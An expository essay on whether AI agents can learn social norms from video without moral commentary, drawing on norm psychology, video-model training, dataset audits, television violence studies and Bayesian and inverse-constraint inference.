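# Whether video can teach social norms without spoken or written moral commentary

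## What video shows of a social norm and what it leaves out

Social norms are rules of conduct, such as waiting in line or keeping quiet in a library, that members of a group expect one another to follow and blame one another for breaking. Developers have exposed AI systems to these rules mostly through text, by training language models on large collections of writing in which people state rules, give reasons for them and complain about one another. Developers of robots now also train on video of people doing ordinary tasks, in some cases tens of thousands of hours of it. Video mostly shows how people behave without stating the rules they follow. Whether an agent can learn from it which conduct is permitted, and not only which is common, depends first on what a recording contains.

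A silent video from a ceiling camera might show a cafeteria at lunchtime. Nearly all the diners carry their trays to a rack by the kitchen door before they leave. One man leaves his tray on the table, and a few minutes later a woman in an apron picks it up. A viewer learns what people do with their trays, roughly how many do it, and who picked up the tray that was left, but can't tell whether the man broke a rule. Clearing tables may be the woman's job, and the others may use the rack only because it is on their way out.

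Suppose a notice then goes up beside the rack: "Please stop leaving trays on the tables. We have two people on at lunch and they can't clear up after you. It's inconsiderate. Visitors with small children, leave yours and we'll get it." The notice contains a rule, a reason, some blame and a limit on who the rule covers. Moral commentary means words that state a rule, give its reason, or praise or blame conduct. Conduct-only footage is video with no moral commentary in its speech, captions or titles. The notice also leaves out how many diners take their trays back, and a reader might fairly guess that most don't.

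### Norms, habits and sanctions

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a conference paper on what a robot would need in order to follow human norms, also uses the cafeteria as an example of a place where people work out what others expect by looking around. Under the paper's working definition, an instruction to do or not do something in a given context is a norm if enough members of the community follow it and demand that each other follow it. Getting in line to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because plenty of people do it and nobody demands it of anyone else.

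These two conditions correspond to an older distinction in social psychology, which *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) made central to its account of how norms affect behaviour. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do in a given situation, and an injunctive norm is what most of them approve or disapprove of. People follow descriptive norms because what everyone does is probably sensible, and injunctive norms because they expect sanctions. A sanction is any response that puts the violator at a disadvantage or marks the violation as wrong, from a frown to a punishment. A norm can exist without any sanctions occurring. If every diner clears up, nobody has occasion to frown, and a camera could run for a month without recording a sanction.

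What people commonly do (the descriptive norm) can differ from what they approve of (the injunctive norm), as Cialdini and colleagues showed in a hospital parking garage. They either cleaned the floor or littered it with wrappers, cups and handbills. As each of 139 visitors walked to a car, an accomplice came the other way and either dropped a handbill or just walked past. The visitor then found another handbill under the windshield wiper, with no bin in sight. In the littered garage 41 percent threw it on the ground, compared with 11 percent in the clean one. When the accomplice had just littered, which drew attention to the floor, the figures were 54 and 6 percent. Americans disapproved of littering in both garages. But a camera in the littered garage would have recorded a small majority littering after the accomplice did, and a learner that only counted what people did would have learned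 the descriptive norm and missed the injunctive one.

The same work offers weaker evidence that a single violation can reduce littering. People littered less after someone else littered in a clean garage (6 percent against 14) and when one handbill lay on a clean amusement-park path (10 percent against 18), but neither drop was statistically significant. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text that follows up classic studies, a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues confirmed that the state of the surroundings matters but found that even a single piece of litter can lead people to litter. An isolated violation on film may therefore suggest to some observers that there is a rule against the act and to others that the act is acceptable.

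Norms also differ in purpose. Moral rules forbid harm and unfairness. Conventional rules settle things like dress and greetings, where another group could do the opposite without wronging anybody. Developmental psychologists, following Elliot Turiel, usually tell them apart by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it. Hitting a classmate would still be wrong, but coming to school in pyjamas would not. The tray rule has elements of both, since who clears the tables is a local arrangement, but ignoring it leaves someone else with the work. Silent footage leaves Turiel's question out, and the conduct may look the same whichever kind of rule people are following. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) notes that young children may help and share because they care about the other person, or because adults taught them to, just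 as adults taught them to shake hands with the right hand.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* represents a norm as a relation D(A, C) between an action A and a context C, whose terms a learner has to fill in. The value of D runs from 0 for prohibited, through 0.5 for optional, to 1 for prescribed, and an interval around the estimate represents how widely the community follows the norm. Norms depend heavily on context. When the researchers asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 percent of the norms they named were specific to the scene. For the trays, silent video supplies A, much of C, and some evidence of how widely people follow the norm. The notice adds the value of D, which everyday words for rules grade finely, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden".

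### How models learn from text and from video

A text-pretrained model is one that developers first train to predict large amounts of written language. It begins as a network of adjustable numbers. Training software splits text into words and parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to every piece that could follow a given passage. The software then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the piece that did come next, which means reducing −log p(next piece | all earlier pieces). It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody has to mark a sentence as moral instruction. If the text is full of complaints about uncleared trays, and the network gives "generous" a higher probability than "rude" after "he left his tray for someone else to clear, which was", training will tend to correct the mistake.

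Video models are trained to predict images. One common method compresses a clip into a smaller grid of numbers, leaves the first frame intact and mixes random noise into the later ones. If z is the clean video, ε the noise and σ the share of noise, the network receives z + σ(ε − z) and is trained to output ε − z, the difference between the noise and the clean video, by minimising the squared error. A trained network can start from one real frame plus pure noise and generate a plausible continuation. Given a first frame of a diner with an empty plate, it should generate the diner walking to the rack.

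A model that predicts diners will carry their trays to the rack captures a descriptive norm, but its squared error doesn't depend on why they do it. Approval or disapproval affects the error only when it is visible in the video. If people regularly stare at a man who abandons his tray, the model has to predict the stares to predict the next few seconds well.

It is doubtful that current models would pick up a cue as small as a frown at the next table. Critics of training models to predict video have argued that it favours whatever fills the frame and is easy to predict. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, using first-person recordings of people handling objects. They trained video models on between 300 and 30,000 hours of footage, had them predict 150 unfamiliar clips, and measured how well the predicted outlines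 of hands and objects overlapped with the real ones. Predictions of both improved with a hundred times more data, but remained much less accurate for objects than for hands. In one example, the hands are almost exactly in the right place, but the sheet of paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout. The study did not test social cues, but a frown takes up less of the picture than a sheet of paper does, so more footage alone may not be enough to teach it.

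An agent must also act, but a video does not record the commands that produced the movements it shows. Learning to act from such recordings is called imitation from observation, and researchers have several ways of filling in the missing actions.

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) infers actions from pairs of consecutive video frames. One network compresses the difference between the two frames into a short list of numbers, and a second network reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and that list. Because the list is too short to hold the whole picture, and training penalises unnecessary information in it, it ends up holding mainly the movement. The list then stands in for the action, and similar movements by people and by robots get similar lists. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses estimates of the position, orientation and openness of both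 hands, given as sixteen numbers for each moment. With 1,000 hours of video and no hand data, its robot policy later succeeded in 13.0 percent of simulated trials with unfamiliar backgrounds. With hand data for about half the footage, it succeeded in 34.8 percent.

From video, the agent recovers a motion, such as "lift, carry, set down". It has to infer more to get from that motion to "return the tray", and more still to get to "return the tray because the others expect it".

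### Agents that learn from human video in 2026

Most robot models of recent years were built from models that handle language. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines a vision-language-action model as a vision-language model adapted to turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The newer world-action models start from a video model. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) uses the term for models that predict future frames and actions together, given an instruction and camera images.

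The humanoid home robot NEO runs on a related design. Its maker, 1X (2026), started with a video generator trained on web video and trained it further on 900 hours of first-person human footage, then on 70 hours of robot data. Given a written prompt and a starting frame, the generator produces a short video of NEO doing the task. A second model works out the movements that would lead from frame to frame, and the robot carries them out. HumanWAM-Vanilla, which Ma and colleagues released in November 2026, learned from 50,000 hours of first-person human video before any robot training. On physical robots, with the tablecloth and lighting changed, it averaged 67.5 percent success over four tasks, compared with 2.5 percent for the same kind of model without the human video. Training on video of people clearly teaches a robot a good deal about handling things. These tests did not include any task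 that the robot could complete while behaving badly.

### Four kinds of footage

Video of the cafeteria could reach a model in four forms, and they differ in how much they reveal about the norm.

- Silent conduct. Diners carry trays to the rack. The model gets the behaviour, the setting and a sense of how usual it is.
- Conduct with visible reactions. The man leaves his tray, a woman at the next table stares at him and shakes her head, and he comes back for it. There are still no words, but there is now a sanction.
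- Conduct with speech. Somebody calls out "You can't leave that there." Much recorded speech, of course, is about something else.
- Conduct with captions, titles or comments. These words come from outside the scene: from the person who uploaded the clip, from viewers, or from annotators and captioning software. "Rude customer leaves mess for staff" is one possible title, and "a man walks away from a table" is another.

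Conduct-only footage can show silent conduct or conduct with visible reactions. It can also have a soundtrack or a caption, provided the words contain no judgement of the conduct. For example, the caption "Person places tray on rack" describes an action without evaluating it.

In practice, "video" usually means video paired with text. Every clip in Ma and colleagues' corpus has a language description, and for the largest source a language model wrote captions of the activities and motions. Gao and colleagues paired each recording in their main dataset with a text description of the task. 1X had a vision-language model expand brief task descriptions into detailed captions, and human judges then accepted more of the generated videos on all three test sets. Only the version of NEO's model with both human footage and the longer captions ever succeeded in scrubbing a dish.

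Text also enters through the models that these systems are built on. Ma and colleagues pretrained HumanWAM-Vanilla only on human video, but they built it on an existing generator that takes written prompts. Two of the three video models that Dong and colleagues trained had been adapted from a vision-language model. None of these captions need contain praise or blame, but if a robot trained this way returned its tray to the rack, an observer could not tell whether it had learned to do so from the footage, the captions or the text used to train the underlying model.

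### Why people expect video to fail, or to work

People who doubt that conduct can teach norms point out that one action fits many explanations. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a person carrying someone else's suitcase off a train, who may want to help, to steal it, to arrange a date, or to spite a traveller who has just struggled to get it aboard. It is also hard to tell from conduct alone whether people are following a rule. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to learn from video, because a person who obeys one usually does nothing that a camera could record. Norms also differ by role, so an observer who took the pupils' conduct as the rule for everyone in a classroom would wrongly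 conclude that the teacher keeps breaking it.

The paper concludes that observation alone will not produce agents competent in norms. Part of its argument relied on the weakness of scene recognition and learning algorithms at the time, and that part is now out of date. The rest of the argument is that observation leaves out evidence an agent needs, which better algorithms do not supply.

One reason to think video can teach norms is that people seem to learn them with little commentary. The same paper, drawing on developmental studies, holds that children readily infer norms from others' behaviour from the age of two or three. It adds that signs stating a norm are rare and spoken instruction possibly rarer. Video can also show norms that writing tends to omit because everyone takes them for granted. An hour of footage shows diners sitting on chairs and putting their plates on tables hundreds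 of times, though no notice asks them to. What people approve of is also often what they typically do, as Cialdini and colleagues point out, so the frequency of a behaviour is a reasonable first guide to the norm.

How people behave gives finer clues to a norm than how often they do it. People in a line behave much more alike than people eating ice cream. They also wait their turn when cutting ahead would be easier or more rewarding. When people regularly accept a disadvantage that benefits others, a norm is a likely explanation. To use that clue, though, an observer has to know that the people in line would rather have their ice cream now. A child knows this from wanting ice cream, but a video model would have to work it out from other footage or learn it from text.

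## Checking how much normative evidence a collection of video holds

A collection of video can run to tens of thousands of hours and still contain very few moments in which one person breaks a rule and another visibly disapproves. Because the collection's size doesn't show how many of these moments it contains, people have to audit it by labeling a random sample of clips and counting the moments they find.

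### Sampling and labelling clips

The audit has five steps.

1. Draw clips at random from the whole collection and note the source of each. Researchers on the *National Television Violence Study*, which covered more than 8,000 hours of American television between 1994 and 1997, drew individual programmes at random over nine months of each year. If they had taped whole days or weeks, one school shooting or outbreak of war could have dominated the sample.
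2. Write down the norm at stake, such as "people clear their own trays here". Many clips will have none.
3. Mark whether the person complies with the norm or violates it.
4. With the sound off and all captions and titles hidden, mark any visible reaction, such as a stare, a shake of the head or a sheepish return for the tray.
5. Restore the sound and the text, and mark any words that judge the conduct.

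Labellers record visible reactions before they turn to the words, because someone who has just heard "You can't leave that there" will see disapproval in a fairly blank face.

The length of the clips affects the count. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of norms in television shows, uses 15-second clips because a segment of that length typically contains one norm. But reactions can take longer than that, as in the cafeteria, where a few minutes passed before anyone dealt with the abandoned tray. The violence researchers coded each incident, then the scene around it, then the whole programme, so they could record a punishment that came at the end. An auditor who wants to know what a model could learn should use clips as long as the ones the model will train on.

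At least two people should label the same clips independently, since a label that people can't agree on is poor evidence. *The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime television dramas*, which covered television gun violence and firearm homicides from 2000 to 2018, required research assistants to reach an agreement of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha before they started coding. This measure is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Deciding whether a norm is at stake is harder than spotting violence and guns, which was all those assistants had to do.

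Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection holds 10,000 clips and that 3 percent of them show a violation. That makes 300. A quarter of the violations draw a reaction, which leaves 75, and 60 percent of the reactions are spoken, which accounts for 45. In the other 30 clips the disapproval is only visible:

10,000 × 0.03 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 30

Those 30 clips are spread across every norm in the collection, so if they cover ten norms, each gets three on average. In 225 clips, someone breaks a rule with no consequence, which is three times the number in which somebody reacts. A learner that doesn't already know the rule has no reason to think these people did anything wrong.

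Rare events also make the audit unreliable. A random sample of 1,000 of these clips would contain three cases of purely visible disapproval on average, and about 4 percent of such samples would contain none. If labellers wrongly marked 1 percent of the 9,700 other clips as violations, they would add 97 false cases to the 300 real ones. It is therefore worth checking every apparent violation a second time and spending less time on the rest.

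### Social norms in American and Chinese television

Varimalla and colleagues carried out much of this procedure on four American shows (*Suits*, *The Office*, *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*) and four comparable Chinese workplace shows and sitcoms. In a pilot, asking people to name norms from scratch took too long and produced too much disagreement, so they had Google's Gemini 2.0 model draft the labels: the context, the norm, whose conduct it applied to, whether that person followed it, and the verbal and nonverbal evidence. Three annotators who had grown up in the relevant country then checked and corrected each of the 511 American and 500 Chinese items.

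All three annotators agreed on 54.0 percent of the American items but only 14.2 percent of the Chinese ones, and all three differed on 40.8 percent of the Chinese items. Most of the disagreement seems to be about which norm applies. When annotators agreed on the norm, they agreed fairly well on whether the character had followed it, with Fleiss's kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) between 0.59 and 0.76 on every show.

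The quality of the drafts probably explains part of the gap between the countries. Chinese annotators changed between 42 and 53 percent of the fields, depending on the show, and three people who each rewrite a bad draft will often produce three different versions. American annotators changed 18 to 26 percent, and some of their agreement may come from accepting the same draft. Annotators also reversed or edited the verdict on whether the character had followed the norm in 13.6 percent of American and 26.3 percent of Chinese cases. With error rates anywhere near these, an automatic audit of the invented collection would report far more false violations than real ones.

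For testing models, the researchers kept 542 items on which the annotators agreed, or on which two extra judges settled a two-to-one split. Violations made up 36.3 percent of the American items and 17.1 percent of the Chinese. These figures don't measure how often characters break norms, let alone how often real people do, because Gemini proposed the norms, the filter removed the disputed cases, and the researchers picked comedies partly because their characters misbehave for laughs. A third of the American items concern how to express criticism, and most of the categories are things people do by talking, such as thanking, apologising and refusing. Norms like the one about trays would have to go in a catch-all category.

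Varimalla and colleagues then gave seven downloadable video models from 2024 and 2025 each clip with a transcript and a written statement of the norm. The models had to judge whether the character had followed the norm and cite evidence. When a verdict was right, OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the evidence from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning that the model had noticed the right cue but not interpreted it. On the American clips, the models averaged between 2.37 and 3.08 for verbal evidence and between 2.10 and 2.41 for nonverbal evidence. On the Chinese clips, every model also did worse on nonverbal evidence, and none averaged 3. A 2025 model of this kind would have been a poor choice for finding the 30 silent reactions, though newer models may well do better.

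To see what each source of information contributed, the researchers tested one of the models, InternVL3.5, without the video or without the transcript. They scored it by macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "kept" and "broken", so that it couldn't do well just by favouring the more common answer. For each answer, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is how often the model is right when it gives that answer and R is the share of the true cases it finds. The last row of the table is calculated from the published shares of violations.

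| What the model received | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Video only | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Video and transcript | 71.5 | 56.4 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 49.0 | 43.9 |

Removing the video lowered the model's score by 2 points on the American clips and 14 on the Chinese clips. Varimalla and colleagues report that both drops are statistically significant and conclude that a model needs the video to do well. That conclusion seems too strong for the American shows, where the model scored nearly as well with the transcript alone and not far above chance with the pictures alone.

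On the Chinese clips, the transcript was useless by itself and didn't help when added to the video. The researchers speculate that the transcription software handled Chinese badly, or that Chinese speakers convey more through gesture, gaze and posture. Another possible explanation is subtitles, which Chinese television commonly prints on the picture. If these clips had them, the "video only" model could read the dialogue. An auditor hiding text in the fourth step has to cover subtitles too.

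Even without the transcript, the model had the norm in writing, so the test measured whether it could recognise conduct that fits a stated rule. That is easier than inferring the rule from conduct.

### How often violence goes unpunished on screen

Varimalla and colleagues did not count how often anyone reacted to a violation. The best figures on that come from studies of television violence. The *National Television Violence Study* trained more than fifty students a year as coders, for about sixty hours each, and they agreed at least 80 percent of the time on nearly every measure. They recorded whether violence was punished because earlier research suggested that viewers learn aggression more readily from unpunished violence.

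In 71 percent of violent scenes, nobody showed remorse, criticised the violence or imposed a penalty at the time. More than a third of violent programmes had bad characters who were never punished. Some punishment comes later in the plot, but if a model is trained on short clips, one clip would show the punch and another the arrest, with nothing to connect them. About half of the violent incidents showed no physical harm or pain to the victim, so that evidence of wrongdoing would often be missing too.

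Who commits the violence also matters. "Good" characters started nearly 40 percent of the incidents. *Engaging in Violence on American Television* (2002), a comparison of child, teenage and adult perpetrators, found that children were less likely than adults to be punished for aggression and more likely to appear attractive. A learner that tracked punishment closely could conclude that hitting people is more acceptable for heroes and children. That is partly true for children, since people hold them less responsible.

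A more recent count had similar results. Leon (2020), in *Popular Television's Health and Safety Message*, coded 305 episodes of popular series from 2017, half of the series from streaming services. The perpetrator suffered a bad outcome in 21.5 percent of the 511 violent scenes, compared with 27 percent in the study of the 1997–98 season that Leon was updating. The difference was not statistically significant. Leon's measure differs from the one from the 1990s because it includes injury and property damage, which may be bad luck and not a sanction, and leaves out criticism and remorse. The two sets of figures therefore can't show whether punishment has become rarer, but in both, most violent scenes go unpunished.

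Some of this violence breaks no rule, because people may defend themselves or others, but in Leon's sample only 12.9 percent of the violence was in self-defence and 8.8 percent in defence of someone else. A bigger worry is how few programmes the evidence comes from. *The Walking Dead* alone supplied 125 of the 511 violent scenes, and the ordinary rules about violence hardly apply in a world overrun by zombies. An auditor should therefore report how many separate sources the violations come from, as well as how many clips show them.

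Leon's 19 sexual harassment scenes show how poorly punishment can track wrongdoing. The harasser met a bad outcome in four scenes, and the person harassed did in five. A model that treated bad outcomes as sanctions would have slightly more evidence against the victim than against the harasser. These numbers are tiny, though, and observers agreed only moderately on whether outcomes were good or bad.

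### What people film, stage and remove

Any collection of video reflects choices about what to record and what to keep. A fixed camera in a cafeteria records everyone who passes, but owners usually install cameras at tills, doors and car parks, where they expect trouble, and seldom in places where people expect privacy. The first-person footage that robot developers use has a different bias. The people wearing the cameras know they are being recorded, which gives them good reason to behave well, and many are doing tasks such as folding laundry, which offer little opportunity to wrong anyone. People who take out a phone to film a stranger have usually already noticed something odd, and they often miss how it began.

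Drama has stronger biases, because a story in which everyone behaves well is dull. The American racial justice organisation Color of Change reports in *Normalizing Injustice* (2020) that 21 of the 34 prime-time dramas on the four main US networks in autumn 2019 were about crime and law. It argues that most such series make heroes of police and prosecutors who break the rules, and excuse their conduct. That is an advocate's interpretation, but the count alone shows that television drama contains far more crime and law than everyday life does.

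Seatbelt use on screen can be compared with real life, because safety officials count how many people wear seatbelts. In Leon's sample, leaving out period dramas and unclear shots, 54.6 percent of people in moving vehicles wore one. The real American figure was 89.7 percent in 2018. A model that learned from these shows would estimate that nearly half of people don't wear seatbelts, and one that learned from shows of the 1997–98 season, when the on-screen figure was 26 percent, would estimate that most people don't. Varimalla and colleagues defend their use of television by arguing that scripted shows reflect a culture's expectations. That may be true of what people approve of, since writers need their audience to recognise rudeness, but it is a poor assumption about how often people do things.

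YouTube and its competitors then take down graphic violence, nudity and harassment, and developers often filter their training data further. Removing a clip of an assault also removes the bystanders' efforts to stop it, which are among the collection's clearest examples of sanctions. YouTube makes exceptions for documentary and educational footage, so a beating that stays online is more likely to have a reporter's narration. For the gravest wrongs, footage without commentary may be scarcer than footage with it.

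### What people write down

Text has its own bias, because how often people write about something is a bad guide to how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times, while "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and over 100,000 motorcycle crashes that year.

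Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons: speakers leave out what their listeners already know, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, and they talk about what interests people. The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of a sentence. People also leave out unusual things if they are trivial, like a scratch on the left arm. And some knowledge is rarely written down because people learn it before they can talk or by moving about in the world.

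Writing can still reveal what is ordinary. "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows what the speaker expected. Complaints about conduct can be informative in the same way. "He left without even clearing his tray" implies that other people clear theirs. A language model can learn a good deal from such sentences, so reporting bias distorts its estimate of how often people comply more than its understanding of what they demand.

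The two biases overlap. Someone who films an argument on a train and someone who later writes about it both chose it because it was unusual, and the clip's title is also writing. Text differs most from the footage of a camera left running. In an office, that camera would record dozens of people arriving on time for every one who came late, the reverse of the ratio Gordon and Van Durme found.

### Norms that each medium should teach badly

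Text probably conveys norms worst when they are so ordinary that nobody mentions following them and few people break them, such as how close to stand to a stranger, how long to hold someone's gaze, and which way to face in a lift. It probably also gives a poor idea of how widely people follow the rules they complain about others breaking. A model trained only on writing might well predict that lateness is normal, while also correctly predicting that people resent it.

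Footage from cameras left running should have the opposite weakness. It should teach spacing, queueing and tray-clearing well as habits, because it shows them repeatedly. But it contains few sanctions and few examples of rare and serious wrongs such as assault. It should do especially badly on norms whose violation looks like compliance. Lying looks much like telling the truth, and with the sound off nobody could tell a broken confidence from small talk. Theft can look like a favour, as with the suitcase carried off the train.

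Scripted drama supplies examples of lying, theft and assault, often with close-ups of the victims' faces. It is probably a poor guide to how common such acts are and what usually follows them. It is probably also unreliable on precautions like seatbelts, which writers and directors can leave out without spoiling the story. Clips that people choose to film and upload probably provide good evidence about public rudeness but little about quiet courtesy.

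More video of the same kind would not correct these weaknesses. Ten times as much footage of people folding laundry would still show almost no theft, but a small amount of footage from a lost-property office might show a fair number of people deciding whether to hand something in.

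## Inferring a norm from conduct alone

A person who hands in a lost wallet gives up money he could have kept. Someone who watches several strangers do this has reason to suspect a norm, because it is unlikely that they all simply enjoy returning wallets. The strength of this evidence depends on what the strangers wanted and what they would have done if nobody expected anything of them.

### Desires and norms as causes of conduct

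Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people take both into account when they work out the unwritten rules of an unfamiliar place. In their model an action has two possible causes: what the person wants, which varies between individuals, and a norm, which is the same for everybody present. An observer sees only the action and has to reason back to its causes, using Bayes' rule:

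odds of a norm, given the conduct = prior odds × P(conduct | norm) ÷ P(conduct | no norm)

The odds are the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. The prior odds are the odds before the observer has seen anything, and P(conduct | norm) is the probability of the conduct if the norm exists.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newcomer to the cafeteria thinks there is a 0.2 probability that people there expect one another to return their trays. His prior odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Diners would return their trays with probability 0.9 under a norm and 0.3 without one, so each return triples the odds. After five diners have returned their trays, the odds are

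0.25 × 3⁵ = 60.75

and the probability of a norm is about 0.98. Then a sixth diner leaves her tray on the table. People do that with probability 0.1 under a norm and 0.7 without one, so the odds fall to a seventh of what they were and the probability to about 0.90. The newcomer is still fairly confident, and a rebuke from the next table would make him more so.

The figures 0.9 and 0.3 are averages over diners who want different things. Suppose a quarter of them like to leave a clean table, and return their trays 99 percent of the time under a norm and 90 percent of the time without one. The rest would rather not bother, and their figures are 87 and 10 percent. If the newcomer can tell which kind of diner he is watching, he gets much more evidence of a norm from a return by someone who would rather not bother. One such return multiplies the odds of a norm by 8.7, compared with 1.1 for a return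 by someone who likes clean tables, and raises the probability from 0.2 to about 0.69.

The inference also depends on five different people returning their trays. If one woman does so five days running, she may just be tidy, and with the same figures the probability rises only to about 0.51. Five diners are unlikely to all be tidy, so a norm that applies to everyone is the better explanation.

But diners can share a reason that isn't a norm. If the rack stands beside the only exit, perhaps 80 percent would use it whatever anyone expected, and five returns would then raise the probability of a norm only to about 0.31. A newcomer who hasn't noticed the exit and still assumes 30 percent will arrive at 0.98, and the formula won't correct his mistake.

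### How people make the inference

Tan and Ong tested their model by showing two illustrated stories to 200 Americans recruited online. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray behind. In the other, Avery drops a piece of crumpled paper in the street. Some participants estimated the probabilities that the formula needs, such as how likely the norm was to begin with and how likely Bailey was to return a tray unwillingly. Others learned what Bailey or Avery did and then judged how likely the norm was. Tan and Ong put the first group's answers into the formula and compared the results with the second group's judgements.

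People thought the norm less likely after a violation, as the formula predicts. Tan and Ong tried three versions of the model, which differed in whether norms change what people want, what they do, or both. All three correlated closely with people's average judgements (0.83 to 0.98). A version without desires did badly (0.38 for the trays and 0.46 for the litter). A version without norms did worse than the first three on the litter (0.77), but on the trays it had the same correlation as the version Tan and Ong favour (0.94). The litter story therefore provides most of the support for including norms in the model. Participants' direct answers add some support, because they thought Bailey more likely to return the tray if there was a norm, whether or not Bailey wanted to.

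High correlations are also easier to get when comparing averages over a short list of questions, as these do. A more serious limitation is that many participants were certain of both norms before anyone in the stories had acted. Tan and Ong point out that this made it hard to detect whether compliance raised people's confidence. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to violations, but conduct-only footage consists mostly of compliance.

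### Why compliance has to cost something

Most diners would not take food from a stranger's plate even if nobody minded. Suppose a diner leaves a stranger's food alone with probability 0.999 if there is a norm against taking it and 0.99 if there isn't. Each diner who does so multiplies the odds of a norm by about 1.009. After watching 100 such diners, the newcomer who started at a probability of 0.2 reaches only about 0.38. He would have to watch about 600 to learn as much as he did from five returned trays, and a single diner who took a stranger's food would cancel out the evidence from about 250 who didn't.

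Conduct therefore reveals a norm mainly where breaking it would be easier or more rewarding than following it. Prohibitions on acts that few people want to commit leave little trace. Hardly anyone in the footage takes a stranger's chips or eats lunch under the table. Taking the chips would start an argument, while eating under the table would only look odd, but a learner that sees neither has little reason to treat them differently. Many of the gravest prohibitions are of this kind. Most people don't want to stab the person next to them, so a viewer would expect a month without a stabbing whether or not there was a rule against it.

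A camera can film 600 diners in a couple of days, but the weak evidence from each one adds up only if the observer has an accurate estimate of the probability that people would behave the same way without the norm. If that probability is 0.999 and not 0.99, the conduct is equally probable with or without the norm, and no number of diners provides any evidence. The observer would need to know the probability to within a fraction of a percentage point, and he can't learn it from footage of people living under the norm.

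*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews ways for software to identify a society's norms by observing it, and treats detecting prohibitions without enforcement as a separate research question. One approach it covers uses past compliance to estimate how likely it is that an act is prohibited. This should work well enough for acts that tempt people, but poorly for other acts.

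### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Engineers came to the same problem from robotics. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an expert and infers a reward function, a numerical description of the expert's goals, that would explain the expert's behaviour. Inverse constraint learning usually takes the goals as known and infers what the expert avoids while pursuing them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it as inferring from demonstrations the implicit constraints that experts follow.

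Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of someone who usually, but not always, takes the most rewarding path:

P(path) = e^R(path) ÷ Z

Here R is the reward for a path and Z is the sum of e^R over every path the person could take. A constraint removes the paths it rules out from Z, which makes each remaining path more probable. If the excluded paths had a total probability of p, N demonstrations that all avoid them become (1 ÷ (1 − p))^N times as probable. The algorithm picks the constraint with the largest p among those that no demonstration breaks, adds it to the list, and repeats until another constraint would hardly improve the fit.

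Suppose 60 percent of people in a hurry would cut across a lawn, but ten people in a hurry all walk round it. What they did is about 9,500 times as probable if crossing is banned as it is without a ban. If the ban is instead on a route that only one person in a thousand would have taken, it makes all ten avoiding that route only about 1 percent more probable. Conduct is again stronger evidence for rules that hold people back from something they would like to do.

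Scobee and Sastry first simulated agents crossing a grid of 81 squares from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, with several constraints on where and how they could move. Their algorithm inferred most of the constraints from 100 demonstrations, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right would rarely have moved that way anyway. Their second test used a physical obstacle rather than a norm. They estimated 16 volunteers' preferences from walks across an empty space, then recorded the volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

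The algorithm can't tell a norm from an obstacle. It finds what people avoid, whether they can't do it or aren't allowed to. In one of Scobee and Sastry's examples, a driver stays under 100 kilometres an hour because of the speed limit and accelerates gently because the engine can do no better. A robot that only needs to drive like everyone else can treat both as limits, but one carrying an injured passenger would need to know which of them it could exceed.

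The method also requires demonstrations without a single violation. If one person crosses the lawn, the algorithm can't infer a ban, however many others walk round, whereas one abandoned tray only lowered the newcomer's estimate to 0.90. An algorithm that could choose any constraint would also infer that everything nobody had done was forbidden. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by considering only simple constraints and adding them one at a time, but their algorithm still produced many false constraints when it had fewer than ten demonstrations and too lenient a stopping rule.

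In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) vary the task to counter a learner's tendency to forbid too much. Someone who watches a cook make toast learns little about the rest of the kitchen, but if they also watch her wash up and lay the table, they can notice that she never breaks a plate, even when carelessness would save time. In simulated control tasks, their method identified constraints that a learner with only one task would struggle to find.

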